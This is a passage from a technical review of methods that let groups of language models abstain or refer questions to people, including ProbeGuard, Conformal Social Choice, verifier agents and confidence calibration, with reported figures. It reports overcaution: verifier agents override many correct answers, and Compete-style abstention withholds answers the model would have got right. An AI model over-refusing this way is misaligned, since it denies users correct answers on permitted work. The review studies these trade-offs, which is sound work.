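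A simpler rule, acting only when the leading option's average probability was at least 95%, did about as well overall. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensus answers and 26.8% of the right ones. By the same calculation, this rule is worth using when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about twice the benefit of a right one. The researchers acknowledge that simple thresholds are competitive, but see the guarantee and the list of alternatives as their method's advantages.

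If the method's software can't read a model's probabilities, it assigns equal probability to every option. A designer could treat "I don't know" the same way, so that an abstention lowers the group's confidence instead of being left out of the count. Suppose two models give A 95% on a question with ten options, and the third model's reply is handled this way. A then averages 67%, and every other option gets at least 3.3%. With the law cut-off of 0.3%, all ten options would remain, so the question would go to a person. With the mathematics cut-off of 26%, the system would still act on A.

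### Testing a unanimous vote

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes ProbeGuard, which examines how a group reached agreement and then tests that agreement with contrary evidence. Agreement that survives such a test should be more reliable than untested agreement.

The researchers added it to an existing system for multiple-choice medical questions. In the main experiments, the system draws eight answers, each with reasons, from one model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts and answers again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. By then nearly every vote is unanimous, so the level of agreement is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a randomly chosen correct result had more final agreement than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

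The earlier rounds are more informative. Ranking results by first-round agreement put right ones above wrong ones 68% of the time. A score that combined many features of the discussion, such as how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority held out, reached 70%, so most of the benefit came from keeping the first vote. The error rate was 13.4% when the answers agreed immediately and 58.2% when they didn't agree until the fourth round.

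When all eight first-round answers agree, the votes can't help tell right answers from wrong ones. This happened on 746 MedQA questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them. ProbeGuard runs two more tests in such cases. It checks whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another, since answers based on a shared misconception may come with unrelated justifications. It also has the model write search queries for evidence against the agreed answer, retrieves documents, and asks for all eight answers again with those documents provided.

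Across three sets of medical questions, the contrary evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of wrong unanimous votes and 3.3–5.5% of right ones. The content of the documents caused these reversals. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned no votes without any documents, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong votes.

However, most wrong votes were not overturned, and right votes were far more common to begin with. In a MedQA run with a neutral instruction, the evidence overturned 12.0% of wrong votes (about 12) and 3.6% of right ones (about 23). Overturned votes were therefore more likely to be wrong than votes overall, but most of them were still right.

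ProbeGuard therefore combines the share of answers that survive the challenge with the agreement among the explanations, and answers only if the resulting score is high enough. To set the cut-off, it tries several values on held-out questions and keeps those for which the observed number of errors would be very unlikely if the true error rate exceeded a chosen limit. Of these, it uses the one that answers the most questions. The guarantee covers selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, which Conformal Social Choice doesn't control.

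With an error limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the MedQA questions that had immediate agreement and got 9.0% of those answers wrong. The error rate without a filter was 13.4%, already under the limit, so the filter's practical effect was to lower it to 9.0%. Per 100 questions, it withheld about 36 right answers to stop eight wrong ones. If a withheld answer scores 0, the filter raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4.3 times the credit for a right one, which may well be true in medicine.

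More held-out questions from the same exam raised coverage to 89% at the 15% limit. They also made a 10% limit possible, and at that limit ProbeGuard answered 22% of the questions and got 6.5% of those wrong. Held-out questions from a different source can spoil the calibration. When the researchers pooled two medical question sets, they could not certify any answers, because the two sets had different error rates.

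On the questions with immediate agreement, the probability that the model assigned to its own text ranked right answers above wrong ones 68.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the two tests together. Combining all three signals raised this to 73.0%. Using the probability also takes less computation than the tests. The challenge alone took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers. A designer with access to the model's probabilities might start with those and add the challenge where mistakes would be serious.

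### Letting one model withhold another's answer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, had already used other models to decide when a model should abstain. They proposed two methods:

- **Cooperate:** other models, or the same model prompted to act as experts in different fields, review a proposed answer. A judge model reads the reviews and accepts or rejects the answer.
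- **Compete:** other models write passages in support of alternative answers. The first model answers again after reading each passage, and abstains if its answer changes in most of these trials.

Compete measures how readily a model conforms and treats that readiness as a sign that the model should not have answered. ProbeGuard's challenge works on the same principle but uses retrieved documents.

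The researchers compared both methods with 11 others on three models and four sets of questions. One of the two did best in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and improved the accuracy of decisions to answer or abstain by up to 19.3%. But according to calculations from the published scores, ChatGPT answered only about a third of the MMLU questions under Compete. It was right on 95% of those, but would also have been right on more than half of the questions it declined.

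In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) had one agent propose an answer and a second, the verifier, either approve it or override it with "I don't know". In a longer version, the verifier can also ask for revisions, and the system abstains if the two agents still disagree in the third round.

The researchers tested this on 2,079 questions about images and long documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by hiding part of an image or removing a page. The table compares a single model, the same model with a prompt that described the consequences of wrong answers, and the two-agent system with an ordinary prompt.

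| System | Image questions: answerable, right | Image questions: unanswerable, abstained | Document questions: answerable, right | Document questions: unanswerable, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude with a warning | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude with a verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% | 46.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
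| GPT-5 with a warning | 61.8% | 37.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 69.4% |

The verifier overrode the proposed answer in 27–52% of cases. It made the systems abstain much more often when abstaining was justified, but it also blocked many correct answers. When the researchers removed it, the systems abstained on fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions. They conclude that abstention in these groups is "enforced rather than emergent", meaning it came from the verifier's role, not from the agents' exchange.

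Much of the gain did not require a second agent. For Claude on document questions, the warning alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 54 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by less than three. The verifier raised abstention by 14 points more than the warning did, but it also lowered accuracy by 18 points more. Adding rounds between the agents did not consistently help. A verifier's override can be as baseless as a single model's "I don't know", so designers should also test verifiers on answerable questions.

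### Can a filter know more than the models?

Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that a filter applied after a discussion can be only as good as the models' ability to assess their own accuracy. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions and keeps beneficial ones must identify which original answers were right. Identifying them would already solve most of the problem.

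Hu measured how well several signals, including stated confidence, answer probabilities and the models' internal activations, could rank right answers above wrong ones. Across six families of open models, the best signals did so 64–89% of the time. One confidence filter blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Altering the internal activations linked to correctness changed how often models revised, but did not separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones. In a mathematical model of group debate, a filter would need to rank right answers above wrong ones about 96% of the time to keep groups from settling on a shared mistake.

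The same argument applies to withholding a group's final answer, since stopping only wrong answers requires identifying which answers are wrong. An imperfect filter can still be worth using, though. The 96% figure is for a filter that restores the original answer, which may also be wrong, whereas a group that can abstain has the safer option of returning no answer. Conformal Social Choice and ProbeGuard both separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, but both still raise the score if wrong answers are penalized heavily enough.

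The limit also applies only to information the models already have. ProbeGuard adds documents, but its ranking score of 68.5% on unanimous votes is within the range Hu found without new evidence. The models and questions differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that ProbeGuard has exceeded the limit.

Calibration doesn't remove the limit either. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies how to combine two agents' confidence after a debate. If two agents give the same answer with 65% confidence each and their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 78%, which is enough to answer when *L* = 3. After a debate, this figure is too high because the agents partly repeat each other's evidence. The paper corrects it by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate questions.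 With a discount of 0.75, the probability falls to 72%, and the group should abstain.

The discount made the combined confidence more accurate, but it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence. A group can therefore use it to decide how cautious to be, but not to identify which of two equally confident answers is wrong. The same limit helps explain why Conformal Social Choice and a simple probability threshold perform so similarly, since both start from the same averaged probabilities.

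Hu recommends improving the information agents have before they revise their answers. In the experiments, peers that unanimously gave a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided panel. A designer can choose peers that make different mistakes, retrieve evidence before the discussion, or have an outside tool check the answer.

### Who receives the unanswered question?

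The rules differ in what they assume about the agents, what share of questions the group answers, and what happens to the unanswered questions. The coverage figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the rules.

| Rule | Dependence between agents | Coverage | Guarantee | Who receives an unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote threshold | Shared errors and earlier discussion weaken it | 42% in the example with four of five votes | None, unless the agents' accuracy and independence are known | Nobody; the item stays blank |
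| ReConcile's weighted vote | Shared errors can add up to a large total | 100% | None | Nobody; the group always answers |
| Conformal Social Choice | The guarantee allows for it | 6% in law to 98% in mathematics | The list contains the right answer 95% of the time on average, at a fixed round | A person, with a list of options |
| ProbeGuard | The guarantee allows for it | About 32% of MedQA, counting only immediate agreement | The error rate among answered questions stays below a limit, with stated confidence | A clinician, with the contrary evidence and any record of dissent |
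| Verifier | Weaker if the verifier shares the first agent's errors | 35–60%, with about half of the questions unanswerable | None | The user, who sees "I don't know" |

A blank may be acceptable in a task such as labelling data, where not every item needs an automatic answer. In other settings, the value of abstaining depends largely on the person who takes over. Suppose a reviewer gets 90% of the questions flagged by Conformal Social Choice right. When *L* = 1, the reviewer scores 0.80 per question on these, while the models' agreed answers would score 0.39. Flagging then raises the score if the deduction for each review is less than 0.41 points. If nobody took over, flagging would lower the score.

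The reviewer's accuracy may depend on what the system shows. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find ProbeGuard's records useful. A referral that displays the group's favoured answer could mislead the reviewer in the same way, so a trial should compare such referrals with ones that show only the question and the evidence.
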